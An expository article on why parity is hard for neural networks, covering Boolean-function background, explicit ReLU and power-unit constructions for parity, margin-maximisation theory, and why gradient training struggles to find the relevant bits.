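# How neural networks represent hard Boolean features such as parity

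## What is parity, and in what sense is it hard?

The parity of a string of bits is whether it contains an odd or an even number of ones. Parity is easy to state and, for a short string, easy to work out by counting. But neural networks need far more training to learn it than most rules of similar length, so it has become a standard test case in the theory of what they can compute and learn. It also helps in studying whether a network that has learned an easy fact and a hard fact about its input, and gets both right, reflects the two equally in its internal activity.

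Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, tested this on a small network. Its input is a row of bits, five of which matter (A, W, X, Y and Z). The rest are random noise that the network has to learn to ignore. The paper's main text gives the input length as 32 bits, but its appendix gives 64. The network has two outputs. One must equal A, and the other must equal (W + X + Y + Z) mod 2, which is 1 when an odd number of the four bits are 1 and 0 otherwise.

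By the end of training, the network got both outputs right on every example in a held-out test set. But activity in the last hidden layer, which feeds both outputs, varied with A far more than with the parity. The reason isn't obvious, because each output carries one bit, each is 1 about half the time, and training penalises mistakes on both in the same way. If a layer's activity were a good guide to what the network uses that layer for, we would expect it to vary with A and the parity to a similar degree.

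### Boolean functions, parity and XOR

A Boolean function takes a row of bits and returns a single bit. A Boolean feature of an input is the value that such a function returns, and often only a few of the input bits affect it. Parity is the Boolean function that returns 1 when an odd number of its bits are 1. Parity on two bits is called XOR ("exclusive or"), and it returns 1 when exactly one of them is 1. When only k of the n input bits affect the parity, the function is called a sparse parity, or (n, k)-parity. The hard output above is a sparse parity with k = 4.

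Much of the mathematics gets simpler if we write +1 in place of 0 and −1 in place of 1, as O'Donnell (2021) does in a textbook on Boolean functions. This turns parity into multiplication, although it looks backwards because "true" becomes −1. Each 1 in the original string contributes a factor of −1, so the product is −1 exactly when the number of ones is odd. For XOR, the two notations correspond as follows.

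| X | Y | X XOR Y | X and Y in ±1 form | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | +1, +1 | +1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | +1, −1 | −1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | −1, +1 | −1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −1, −1 | +1 |

If the four rows are plotted as the corners of a square, the two "true" rows lie at opposite corners and the two "false" rows at the other two. No straight line separates the true corners from the false ones. Such a line would need weights u and v and a constant b that make uX + vY + b positive on the true rows and zero or negative on the false ones. The true rows require v + b > 0 and u + b > 0, which add up to u + v + 2b > 0. The false rows require b ≤ 0 and u + v + b ≤ 0, which add up to u + v + 2b ≤ 0, contradicting the first sum.

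According to the course chapter *The XOR Problem*, XOR (parity on two bits) is the simplest Boolean function that a single-layer perceptron, an early neural network with no layers between its input and output, cannot compute. The chapter also names this result as one cause of a slump in neural network research from roughly 1969 to 1986.

### Why three bits out of four are no help

Parity is uncorrelated with every strict subset of its own bits, and the fact that no straight line separates XOR's outputs is one case of this property. *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* (2026) defines the correlation between two Boolean functions as how far the share of inputs on which they agree lies from one half. When the functions take values ±1, correlation can be found from the average of their product over all inputs. The product is +1 where they agree and −1 where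 they don't, so an average of zero means they agree on exactly half the inputs, the same as guessing.

The product of the four-bit parity, WXYZ, and the parity of the first three bits, WXY, is W²X²Y²Z. This equals Z because any ±1 number squared is 1, and Z averages to zero because it is +1 on half the inputs and −1 on the other half. For any other strict subset of the bits, the shared bits also cancel, leaving a product of the unshared bits that averages to zero.

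No function of only three of the bits W, X, Y and Z correlates with the parity of all four. O'Donnell shows that every function of some bits is a weighted sum of the parities of their subsets, and none of the parities of subsets of three bits correlates with the parity of all four. For example, once W, X and Y are fixed, Z is still equally likely to take either value, and that value determines the parity.

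Unlike parity, AND, which is true only when both its bits are true, can be partly predicted from one bit. In ±1 form it equals ½ + ½X + ½Y − ½XY, and the coefficient ½ on X means that AND agrees with X on three quarters of inputs. A learner that uses only X therefore does better than chance on AND. Parity agrees with any single bit on only half of inputs, and formal results on how hard parity is to learn build on this lack of partial progress.

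*Sensitivity as a Complexity Measure for Sequence Classification Tasks* (2021), crediting Minsky and Papert (1969), states that no linear function approximates parity better than chance. This claim applies to a weighted sum of the bits before any threshold is applied. Thresholding the sum is a nonlinear step that combines the bits, and the result can match parity more often than chance. For example, OR can be computed by thresholding a weighted sum, and it agrees with XOR, the two-bit case of parity, on three of the four rows of the truth table.

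### Sensitivity

Sensitivity is a common way to rank Boolean functions. A function's sensitivity at a given input is the number of bits that would each change the output if flipped alone. Average sensitivity is the mean of this number over all inputs, and maximum sensitivity is its largest value at any input.

| Function | Average sensitivity | Maximum sensitivity | Can a straight cut compute it? |
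|---|---|---|---|
| Single bit | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| AND of two bits | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| XOR of two bits | 2 | 2 | No |
| Parity of four bits | 4 | 4 | No |

AND of two bits shows how a function's maximum and average sensitivity can differ. When both bits are 1, flipping either changes the answer. When both are 0, flipping either one does nothing, and in the two mixed cases exactly one flip changes the answer. The average of 2, 0, 1 and 1 is 1, the same as for a function that returns a single bit, but AND's maximum is 2 rather than 1. For parity, the maximum and average are equal because every flip changes the answer at every input. Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022) note in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* that a function of k bits has average sensitivity of at most k, and that parity reaches this bound.

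Sensitivity is an imperfect measure of difficulty. The AND of four bits has an average sensitivity of only ½, lower than that of a single bit, because it is 0 on fifteen of its sixteen inputs and flipping a bit rarely changes its value. The comparison is fairer among balanced functions, which are true on exactly half of all inputs. O'Donnell's results imply that a balanced function has an average sensitivity of at least 1, and that only a single bit or its negation reaches this minimum. The two features in the opening experiment therefore have the lowest and highest average sensitivities possible for balanced functions of up to four bits.

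### Units, layers and readouts

A neural network is built from units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and applies a nonlinear function to the result. A popular choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. Units that receive the same inputs form a layer. *Multilayer Perceptrons*, by Grosse and Ba, defines a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, as a network in which every unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer. Without the nonlinear function, a network of any depth would fail on XOR, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum.

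The MLP in the opening example has four hidden layers (layers between input and output), with 256, 128, 64 and 64 units. Lampinen and colleagues used a "leaky" ReLU, which multiplies negative sums by 0.01 instead of returning zero. The weights start random. Each training step measures the error on a set of examples, uses the gradient to find which direction of change in each weight would reduce that error, and moves all the weights slightly that way.

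For a given input, each unit in a layer takes a value called its activation, and the list of activations across the layer is the representation of that input. Each output is a linear readout of the last hidden layer, or penultimate layer, meaning a weighted sum that counts as "yes" above a threshold and "no" below it. This readout is a straight cut, which fails on XOR. To get parity right, the earlier layers must rearrange the inputs so that a straight cut works. The course chapter *Breaking Through* presents the main job of hidden layers as moving the input into new coordinates in which classes that no line could separate become separable. Parity must therefore be present in the penultimate layer in a form that a weighted sum can pick up, even if it accounts for little of the activity there.

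### Four meanings of "hard"

Parity can be called hard in several senses. Lampinen and colleagues list three for their pair of features: the size of the network needed, the number of training updates and the amount of data. A fourth is whether the feature can be read out before any training.

A network can read out a single bit without a hidden layer by putting all its weight on that bit. Parity needs at least one hidden layer because no single straight cut separates inputs with an odd number of 1s from those with an even number. This requirement concerns what networks can express, regardless of whether training would find the right weights.

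Lampinen and colleagues trained a network for up to 500,000 updates, each using all 4,096 training examples. On that scale, the network learned the easy feature almost immediately and the parity much more slowly.

The amount of data needed depends on the learning method. There are 635,376 ways to choose four bits out of 64, and each random example rules out about half of the remaining wrong choices, because the parities of two different subsets agree on only half of all inputs. About thirty examples would therefore almost certainly be enough to find the right four bits by checking every candidate, but gradient training doesn't do this and needs many more.

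How many more examples are needed depends on the input distribution as well as the feature. When the input bits are independent, earlier theory predicts that the number of examples grows as a power of the input's length, with the exponent set by the target function. Cornacchia and Massoulié (2026), in *Learning with Shallow Neural Networks on Cluster-Structured Features*, studied inputs that come in clusters, each containing many noisy copies of one hidden bit. They proved that, with a fixed number of hidden bits and a strong enough signal, a simplified form of gradient training needs a number of examples that barely grows with the input's length, whatever function of the hidden bits it must learn. The opening experiment has a mild version of this redundancy, but only for the easy feature. In the main runs, the easy bit appears at four input positions, to match the number of inputs that the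 parity uses.

Lampinen and colleagues report that a linear classifier can decode the easy bit from the penultimate layer of an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy. Random weights mix the input bits but preserve enough information for a suitable weighted sum of the 64 mixtures to recover the easy bit. The bit's four copies presumably help. The network therefore has little to learn for this feature beyond the readout. Parity lacks this advantage because no weighted sum of the input bits correlates with it.

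A function can be hard in one of these senses and easy in another. The AND of four bits, for example, needs only one unit, but only one in sixteen random inputs is a positive example. Hardness in every sense also depends on how the input is encoded. If an engineer supplied W XOR X XOR Y XOR Z as an extra input bit, the parity would be exactly as easy as A. Without that bit, the four-bit parity is harder than A by every measure, so the labels "easy" and "hard" are uncontroversial, but comparing the two can't show which kind of hardness is responsible for what happens inside the network.

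### Feature, computation and representation

Lampinen and colleagues distinguish features, computations and representations, which people often conflate in everyday talk about networks. A feature is a property of the input, even if no network detects it. The computation is the network's behaviour, meaning its mapping from inputs to answers. The representation is the pattern of activations along the way. They use "feature representation" for the part of that pattern that is predictable from the feature's value, whether or not that part causes the network's answers.

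Two networks can perform the same computation with very different representations. For example, the activation of a unit in the penultimate layer might depend only on parity. Multiplying the unit's incoming weights and bias by ten makes its activation ten times larger, and dividing its outgoing weights by ten then leaves every output unchanged. The variance of the activation is now a hundred times larger, but the network's accuracy is the same. A network can therefore compute both parity and the easy bit perfectly whether parity accounts for more of the penultimate layer's variance, the easy bit does, or the two account for equal amounts. Gradient training from random weights produces a layer in which the easy bit accounts for more.

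## How can a layer of neurons compute parity?

A hidden layer can transform its inputs in several ways that let a weighted sum of its units compute parity. These transformations produce quite different hidden activity. Some need only a few units, while others need a number that doubles with each added input bit.

### Counting the ones

The cheapest method relies on the fact that parity depends on how many of the relevant bits are 1, and not on which ones. Every hidden unit gets a weight of 1 on each relevant bit and 0 on the noise, so every unit receives the same count, s = W + X + Y + Z. The units differ only in the constant they add, which sets the count at which each becomes active. For four bits in 0/1 form:

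parity = s − 2·ReLU(s − 1) + 2·ReLU(s − 2) − 2·ReLU(s − 3)

The count s is never negative, so the first term equals ReLU(s), and the formula needs four units. Checking the formula requires testing only five possible counts.

| s | ReLU(s) | ReLU(s − 1) | ReLU(s − 2) | ReLU(s − 3) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 − 2 = 0 |
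| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 − 4 + 2 = 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 − 6 + 4 − 2 = 0 |

The output zigzags as s increases. Its slope starts at 1 and reverses each time another unit becomes active.

Peri, Febbe and Fanelli (2026), in *Spectral Higher-Order Neural Networks Have Sharp Expressivity Bounds*, prove that k ReLU units and a constant added at the output are enough to compute the parity of k bits. Earlier work that they cite had shown this for units with threshold-like activations. In their construction, one more unit becomes active each time the number of 1s goes up by one. The output constant can therefore be set to give the right answer for a count of zero, then the first unit's output weight to give the right answer for a count of one, and so on, without changing the earlier answers. With different output weights, the same hidden layer could compute any function of the count, such as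 "exactly two of the bits are 1".

The size of the weights matters as well as the number of units, because gradient training would struggle to reach a solution with enormous weights. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (Shoshani and Shamir, 2025) gives a counting network with k + 1 units that outputs the ±1 parity exactly. The vector of all its weights and constants has a Euclidean length of at most 6k^(3/2). For four bits this bound is 48, and the actual length is about 23. The network's zigzag bends halfway between the possible values of the sum, which requires output weights of up to 4k, or 16 for four bits. The formula above bends at the possible values themselves and needs no output weight larger than 2. Both show that a small network with moderate weights can compute parity, so when training fails to learn it, the cause must lie in the training.

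### One unit for each pattern

Counting only works for functions that depend solely on how many of the relevant bits are 1. A hidden layer can compute any Boolean function by storing its truth table, with one unit for each combination of the relevant bits. *A Tale of Two Circuits* (Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla, 2023) uses this idea to compute the parity of k bits with 2^k ReLU units.

In ±1 form, the unit for the pattern W = +1, X = −1, Y = −1, Z = +1 computes ReLU(W − X − Y + Z − 3). The four terms add up to 4 on that pattern, so the activation is 1. Each changed bit lowers the sum by 2, so any other input gives at most 2 − 3 = −1, which the ReLU turns into 0. Exactly one of the sixteen detectors is therefore active on each input. Its output weight is +1 if its pattern has an even number of ones and −1 if it has an odd number.

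Each detector computes an AND over all the relevant bits, with some of the bits negated. *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization* (Ghoukasian and Kratsios, 2026) describes the corresponding logical notation, a "sum of products", in which an OR joins several such ANDs. This notation is compact for many functions because terms merge. If a function is true whenever W is 1, regardless of X, the single term W replaces both "W and X" and "W and not X". Parity allows no merging, because flipping any relevant bit changes the answer. The parity of four bits therefore needs eight terms, one for each odd pattern, and the parity of ten bits needs 512.

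A neural network can do slightly better than this because its readout can subtract as well as add. Merrill and colleagues give a network with six units for three bits, where a full set of detectors would need eight. Four of the units detect the four patterns whose product is +1. The other two are broader, and each is active on two of the patterns with product −1 and one with product +1. The detectors have output weights of +10 and the broad units have output weights of −1, so a detector outweighs a broad unit when both are active.

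They also give a network with only four units for three bits, which is a counting network. If X is now the sum of the three ±1 bits, the output is 1 + 2·ReLU(X − 1) − ReLU(X + 1) − ReLU(−X − 1). The leading 1 comes from a unit with constant activation.

| Sum X | Bits equal to −1 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 + 4 − 4 − 0 = +1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 + 0 − 2 − 0 = −1 |
| −1 | 2 | 1 + 0 − 0 − 0 = +1 |
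| −3 | 3 | 1 + 0 − 0 − 2 = −1 |

This network is smaller than any that training produced in Merrill and colleagues' own experiments, so a trained network won't necessarily contain the smallest solution.

Adding depth is another way to avoid building a full truth table. Ghoukasian and Kratsios allow XOR as a building block alongside AND and OR. Their method first infers a logical circuit from examples, then converts it into a ReLU network in which a known group of units computes each gate. Four-bit parity, for example, can be written as the circuit (W XOR X) XOR (Y XOR Z). The counting formula for two bits, a + b − 2·ReLU(a + b − 1), computes each XOR with two units, so the circuit takes six units, with four in one layer for the two pairs and two in the next layer to combine the results.

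### Multiplying the bits

In ±1 form parity is a product, and squaring is a way to get products out of sums:

(X + Y)² − (X − Y)² = 4XY

Two units are thus enough to compute XOR if they square their weighted sums instead of applying a ReLU. The difference between their outputs is 4 − 0 = 4 when the bits agree and 0 − 4 = −4 when they differ.

A single layer of squaring units can't compute the parity of four bits, because the square of a weighted sum contains products of at most two bits, and no combination of those correlates with the parity of all four. Fourth powers contain the product WXYZ along with many unwanted terms, and eight units are enough to cancel the unwanted ones. Each unit computes (W ± X ± Y ± Z)⁴ with a different choice of signs. The output adds the units with an even number of minus signs and subtracts the others, which leaves 192·WXYZ.

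When all four bits are +1, the unit with no minus signs gives 4⁴ = 256. The three units with one minus sign give 2⁴ = 16 each, the three with two minus signs give 0, and the unit with three minus signs gives (−2)⁴ = 16. The total is 256 − 48 + 0 − 16 = 192, and flipping any bit changes it to −192.

| Method | Activation | Units for k bits | Four bits | Ten bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | ReLU | k | 4 | 10 |
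| Pattern detectors | ReLU | 2^k | 16 | 1,024 |
| Products | k-th power | 2^(k−1) | 8 | 512 |

### The solution with the largest margin

All of these networks compute parity, so we can't predict from accuracy alone which of them training will favour. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) work this out for a simplified network in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*. The network has one hidden layer with k-th-power activations, no bias terms, and two outputs, one scoring each possible answer.

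The margin on an example is the score of the correct answer minus the score of the wrong one. The margin on a dataset is the smallest margin of any example in it. Larger weights scale up all the scores, so margins can be compared fairly only between networks whose weights have the same total size. Morwani and colleagues measure this size by treating each unit's incoming and outgoing weights as one vector, raising its length to the power k + 1, and summing over the units. A unit's contribution to the output grows with the same power of that length, so the measure favours neither a few large units nor many small ones.

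Their theorem covers sparse parity with k relevant bits, and it assumes at least 2^(k−1) hidden units. It states that in any network with the largest possible margin, each active unit has the following properties:

- Its incoming weights are non-zero on exactly the k relevant bits.
- Those weights all have the same absolute value, which also equals the length of its outgoing weights.
- Its two outgoing weights are equal and opposite, and they raise the score for a product of +1 if an even number of the incoming weights are negative, and for −1 if an odd number are.

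For four bits, the largest possible margin is about 0.61 when the total size of the weights is 1.

The proof first calculates how much a single unit favours the right answer on average over all inputs. Expanding the k-th power gives a sum of products of bits. Only the product that contains every relevant bit exactly once correlates with parity, since the others leave out at least one relevant bit. Its coefficient is k! times the product of the unit's weights on the relevant bits. A weight on a noise bit uses up some of the allowed size without increasing this coefficient, so its best value is zero. For a fixed sum of squares, a product is largest when its factors are equal in size, so the relevant weights must be equal in size. With four relevant bits, each of these weights is 1/√5, or about 0.45, in a unit of length 1.

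This only maximises the average margin, whereas the theorem is about the smallest. But the eight-unit network of fourth powers, once scaled to size 1, has the same margin on every input, so its smallest margin equals its average, and no network of the same size can have a larger smallest margin.

These units are similar to the pattern detectors. The unit (W − X − Y + Z)⁴ has the same weights as the detector for the pattern +1, −1, −1, +1. Its activation is 256 on that pattern and its opposite, 16 on any pattern that differs from one of these in a single bit, and 0 on the rest. The condition on signs means that each unit pushes the output towards the correct answer for the patterns that activate it most. Because the power is even, each unit responds equally to a pattern and its opposite, so eight units can cover all sixteen patterns.

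We have reason to expect training to move towards large margins. Networks that choose between answers usually train on the cross-entropy loss, which keeps falling as the correct answer's lead grows but never reaches zero. Once a network gets every example right, it can lower this loss further just by increasing its weights. Regularisation limits this growth by penalising large weights. If the penalty is very slight, the weights grow large before it stops them, and by then the examples with the smallest leads account for nearly all the remaining loss. The best use of a given total weight is then to make the smallest lead, the margin, as large as possible. Morwani and colleagues rely on a theorem by Wei and others (2019), which shows that as the penalty shrinks to zero, the margin of the best solution, adjusted for weight size, approaches the largest possible value.

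The theorem by Wei and others describes the lowest point of the penalised loss, but gradient training may not reach it. Morwani and colleagues also cite results about the training process itself, which hold even without a penalty. According to these results, once the loss is low enough, the weights settle into proportions that satisfy the first-order conditions for a maximum margin, but solutions that aren't the global maximum can also satisfy those conditions. Morwani and colleagues tested one parity problem, training a network with 40 fourth-power units for 30,000 steps on the parity of four bits out of ten. The network's margin approached the theoretical maximum, and its weights had the predicted form.

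It is less clear how much of this applies to ReLU networks. The proof depends on expanding a power into products of bits, which isn't possible with a ReLU. Morwani and colleagues trained a ReLU network on a different task, adding two numbers modulo 71. For this task, the theory for squaring units predicts that each unit's weights follow a wave of a single frequency. In the ReLU network, one frequency accounted for about 90% of the power in a typical unit's weights, compared with almost exactly 100% in a network of squaring units. They take this as a sign that the results may transfer, but they report no such test for parity.

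The theorem also can't carry over unchanged to ReLU networks without added constants, because such a network with one hidden layer can't compute the parity of three bits. For any number z, ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, so when every input bit changes sign, the change in the network's output is a weighted sum of the bits. Three-bit parity changes sign whenever all three bits do, so that weighted sum would have to separate odd from even by itself, which no weighted sum can do. ReLU networks need constants to set their thresholds, and the constants allow solutions, such as counting, that aren't available to the network in the theorem. The finding most likely to carry over is that useful units put their weight on the relevant bits and little on the noise. The support for expecting equal weights and matching signs in a trained ReLU network is weaker.

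### Two codes for XOR

The choice of method also affects what a layer retains about the input. XOR is the smallest example, and Lampinen and colleagues point out two ways to break it into simpler steps:

- AND(OR(X, Y), NOT AND(X, Y)): at least one bit is 1, but not both.
- OR(AND(X, NOT Y), AND(NOT X, Y)): X alone is 1, or Y alone is.

The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) builds XOR in the first way, with two hidden perceptrons and one output perceptron. This is a counting code because both hidden units depend only on the number of inputs that are 1. One is active when that number is at least 1, and the other when it is less than 2. The other decomposition uses a detector for each of the two odd patterns. In 0/1 form, the hidden activations are as follows.

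| X | Y | Counting code: OR, NOT AND | Detector code: X only, Y only | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

A weighted sum of the two activations recovers XOR from either code. In the counting code, XOR is their sum minus 1, and in the detector code, it is their sum.

The two codes lose different information. The counting code gives 01 and 10 the same activations, so later layers cannot recover which bit was 1. In the detector code, 00 and 11 have the same activations, which loses whether both bits were 1 or neither was. No function can convert the counting code into the detector code, because it would have to map (1, 1) to (0, 1) for one input and to (1, 0) for another. The reverse conversion fails in the same way at (0, 0). Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) stress in *Representation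 biases* that this rules out nonlinear conversions as well as linear ones.

The codes also disagree about which inputs are alike. If the distance between two inputs is the number of hidden units on which they differ, the six pairs of inputs compare like this:

| Pair of inputs | Counting code | Detector code |
|---|---|---|
| 00 and 11 | 2 | 0 |
| 01 and 10 | 0 | 2 |
| Each of the other four pairs | 1 | 1 |

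The correlation between the two sets of distances is −1, even though the two networks compute exactly the same function. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, made a similar comparison between two networks with two hidden units each and also found a negative correlation. In practice, separately trained networks that compute XOR show some positive similarity. Hermann and Lampinen suggest that a wide hidden layer probably contains units of both kinds, though it will still tend to favour one solution.

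With four bits there are more codes to choose from. A counting layer separates the five possible counts but merges all inputs with the same count. A layer with detectors for only the eight odd patterns separates those and merges the eight even ones. The circuit of XORs can pair the four bits in three ways, and the pairing determines which inputs its last hidden layer merges. If the pairs are WX and YZ, that layer has the same activations when only W and X are 1 as when all four bits are 0, but different ones when only W and Y are 1. If the pairs are WY and XZ, the reverse is true. Only the full set of sixteen detectors separates every pattern of the relevant bits. Weighted sums of the detectors' activations can produce any of the other codes, but none of those codes can be converted back, because each merges some patterns.

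A feature that is just one input bit, A, offers much less choice of representation. A unit could carry A, 1 − A, or 5A + 2, and twenty units could each carry a different multiple of A. In every case the inputs map to two points, one for each value of A, and a linear map plus a constant can take any two distinct points to any other two. For this reason, Lampinen and colleagues, in their 2025 paper, call all the natural codes for a linear feature linearly equivalent.

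They call a code natural if it could appear in the smallest two-layer network that computes the feature. Without that restriction, a linear feature can have awkward codes too. For example, one unit could detect "A and N" and another "A and not N", where N is a noise bit. Their sum is A, but N can also be read from the layer whenever A is 1, so the layer isn't equivalent to one that carries A alone. A network doesn't need this intermediate step to compute A, but it does need some intermediate step to compute XOR.

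A network with several hidden layers could compute the intermediate values in its early layers and pass on only the parity. Its penultimate layer would then map every input to one of two points, depending on its parity, just as for a single bit. But the readout works equally well if that layer also carries the intermediate values, so the network doesn't need to remove them to get the answers right.

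## How does training find the bits that matter?

The small parity networks in the previous section have weight only on the relevant bits. Training starts from random weights, so it first has to find those bits. This is the hard part when the inputs are uniformly random, because the gradient for a relevant bit is very similar to the gradient for an irrelevant one.

### What the gradient contains

Take a single ReLU unit and write the bits as ±1, so that the label y is the product of the k relevant bits. Suppose the loss is −y times the unit's output, which means that training simply tries to raise the correlation between the output and the label. The gradient for the weight on bit xᵢ is then minus the average, over all inputs, of

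y · xᵢ · g(x),

where g(x) is 1 if the unit is active on input x and 0 otherwise.

The product y · xᵢ is also a parity. If xᵢ is relevant, it cancels one factor of y and leaves the parity of the other k − 1 relevant bits. If xᵢ is irrelevant, it adds a factor and gives a parity of k + 1 bits. The gradient for each weight is therefore the correlation between the unit's on/off pattern and one of these parities, and the relevant bits stand out only if the correlations with the (k − 1)-bit parities are larger than those with the (k + 1)-bit parities. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) calls this difference a Fourier gap, because the Fourier expansion of a Boolean function is a weighted sum of parities.

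They work through the case where every weight starts at 1. The unit is then active whenever most of the bits are +1, and there is an exact formula for how this majority function correlates with any parity. For 31 input bits, the formula gives these gradients:

| Target | Bit | Size of gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Single bit A | A | 0.5 |
| Single bit A | Any other bit | 0 |
| Parity of four bits | Relevant bit | 0.0025 |
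| Parity of four bits | Irrelevant bit | 0.0003 |

For parity, the gradient for a relevant bit is nine times as large as for an irrelevant one, so it does distinguish them, but it is 200 times smaller than the gradient for a single-bit target. Training has to estimate these gradients by averaging over a limited number of examples. Each example contributes +1, −1 or 0, so averaging N of them leaves a random error of about 0.7/√N. It takes about 100,000 examples to reduce this error to the size of the gap between the relevant and irrelevant gradients, whereas a few dozen are plenty for the single-bit target. Barak and colleagues show that for a parity of k bits, the gap shrinks as n^(−(k−1)/2) as the input length n grows, so the number of examples needed to detect it grows roughly as n^(k−1).

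In the experiment by Lampinen and colleagues, every update averages over the same 4,096 examples. For the unit above, a sample of that size would leave an error of about 0.011 in each gradient, more than four times the signal for a relevant bit. Their network has hundreds of units with random weights, so this is only a rough comparison, but it is consistent with the network needing so many more updates to learn the parity than the easy bit.

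### Learning from averages

Kearns (1998) proved a limit on any method that learns from approximate averages. Such a method uses statistical queries, which are requests for the average value of some function of an input and its label. Each answer may be wrong by up to a fixed tolerance. Gradient training roughly fits this description because each entry of a gradient is an average over examples, with some sampling error.

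Parity is hard to find this way because different parities are uncorrelated. For any function with values between −1 and 1, the squares of its correlations with all the candidate parities add up to at most 1. With a tolerance of 0.1, at most 100 candidates can correlate with the function strongly enough to affect the answer. For the others, the answer can be the same as if the labels were coin flips, so one query rules out at most about 100 candidates. There are 635,376 ways to choose four bits out of 64, so an algorithm could need more than 6,000 queries.

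The number of candidates grows roughly as n^k, and so does the number of queries needed at a constant tolerance. In principle, though, a number of examples proportional to k log n is enough to identify the relevant bits. Theorists often write the training time as n^O(k), meaning that the exponent of n is proportional to k, so each extra relevant bit multiplies the time by a fixed power of the input length.

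Methods that use each example exactly can avoid this limit. Shoshani and Shamir point out that parity is a linear equation in arithmetic modulo 2, so Gaussian elimination can find the relevant bits from a number of examples proportional to the input length, n. This works only if the labels are right. Barak and colleagues report that when even a small share of labels are wrong, researchers believe every method needs a number of steps that grows as n to a power proportional to k, the number of relevant bits.

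Shoshani and Shamir argue that the query limit doesn't fully explain why gradient training fails. The limit allows an adversary to choose the errors in the answers, whereas the sampling error in a real gradient is random. It also guarantees only that each algorithm fails on some parity, possibly a different one for each. Yet in practice, training fails on the parity of all the input bits once the input is moderately long, even though there is no subset to search for.

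Training provably fails on every fixed parity with enough relevant bits when the network has one hidden layer of ReLU units and Gaussian starting weights. In this proof, each training step uses the exact gradient over all inputs, plus Gaussian noise. The loss is −1 for a network that computes the parity and 0 for one that has learned nothing. With k relevant bits, the loss almost certainly stays within e^(−k/18) of 0 unless the number of steps, the width or some other setting is exponentially large in k.

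The proof relies on a new result that the squared correlation between the on/off pattern of a unit with random weights and a parity of k bits is less than 6e^(−k/4) on average. When k is large, this makes the gradient so small compared with the added noise that the weights drift at random. The unit with equal weights in the table above is an exception because its correlations shrink only polynomially as k grows, but random starting weights are very unlikely to be close to weights like these.

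The theorem doesn't cover the four-bit parity. For 1,000 training steps, it guarantees nothing unless the parity has at least about 125 relevant bits. Such results also have to assume a reasonable network and starting point. Shoshani and Shamir cite work showing that gradient training can learn any parity if someone designs the network and its starting weights so that training carries out Gaussian elimination.

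### Width, precision and time

A network large enough to represent a parity may still be too small to learn it. In *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories*, Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026) measure both requirements with what they call effective width, the number of independent activity patterns needed to approximate the activity of every unit in a layer. A thousand nearly identical units therefore count as one.

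Once the k relevant bits are known, an effective width proportional to k is enough, regardless of the input length. Finding those bits among n input bits requires an initial effective width of about n^(k−1)τ², where τ is the largest error in any entry of the gradient. This bound is tight up to logarithmic factors, but only for a version of effective width that ignores the signs of the weights. The general lower bound is smaller by a factor of n.

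A wider layer can learn from less precise gradients if each unit adds up a smaller pool of input bits. A pool of s bits provides a clear signal about a relevant bit if it contains the other k − 1 relevant bits. Smaller pools give stronger signals, because the signal scales as s^(−(k−1)/2), but the layer needs more of them to ensure that one contains the right bits. A few units that each add up all n input bits are enough when gradients are very precise, but the layer needs about n^(k−1) units when they are rough.

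Averaging over N fresh examples reduces the squared error in proportion to 1/N. Singh and colleagues therefore predict that effective width multiplied by the number of examples must reach about n^(k−1), so a layer half as wide needs twice as much data. The prediction assumes that information from successive examples adds up even though the weights change between them.

Singh and colleagues tested the prediction on three-bit parities with 5, 7, 9 and 11 input bits. It implies that effective width summed over all training steps should grow as n², where n is the number of input bits, and dividing the measured totals by n² did bring the curves for different lengths roughly together. However, these inputs are very short, and the method gives only an upper bound on effective width. In runs with ten input bits, wider representations fit the training examples sooner, but beyond a certain width they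 did not generalise any sooner. The researchers suggest that the output weights of a very wide layer can fit the examples quickly, which removes the error that would otherwise have trained the hidden layer to pick out the relevant bits.

### Progress behind a flat loss curve

Ordinary training learns sparse parities on short inputs. Barak and colleagues tried fifteen network configurations, including MLPs with one hidden layer of 10, 100 or 1,000 ReLU units. They used inputs of 10, 20 or 30 bits with two, three or four relevant bits, and varied the batch size (the number of examples per update) from 1 to 1,024. They also varied the loss function and the distribution of starting weights. Every update used fresh random examples.

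For every combination, training with at least one of four learning rates solved the problem within 100,000 updates in at least 5 of 25 trials. The number of updates grew roughly as n to a power proportional to k, which is close to the query limit, although the exponent was larger for longer inputs.

In most of these networks, the error stayed near 50% for a long time and then dropped quickly. Three results suggest that training was not searching at random until it hit on the right bits. A random search would sometimes succeed early, but none of a million trials did. The time to success depended mostly on the starting weights, and much less on which examples the network received. Extra width should also speed up a random search, because more units would search in parallel, but the benefit levelled off in wide networks.

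Barak and colleagues argue that training makes steady progress during the plateau, even though the loss stays flat. At first, the Fourier gap makes the gradient slightly larger for relevant bits. Each update moves their weights slightly in a consistent direction, while the effects of sampling error largely cancel. The unit's on/off pattern then depends more on the relevant bits, which makes the next gradients more informative. In their experiments, the largest change in any weight since the start of training grew gradually while the loss was flat. The Fourier gap also tended to widen during training.

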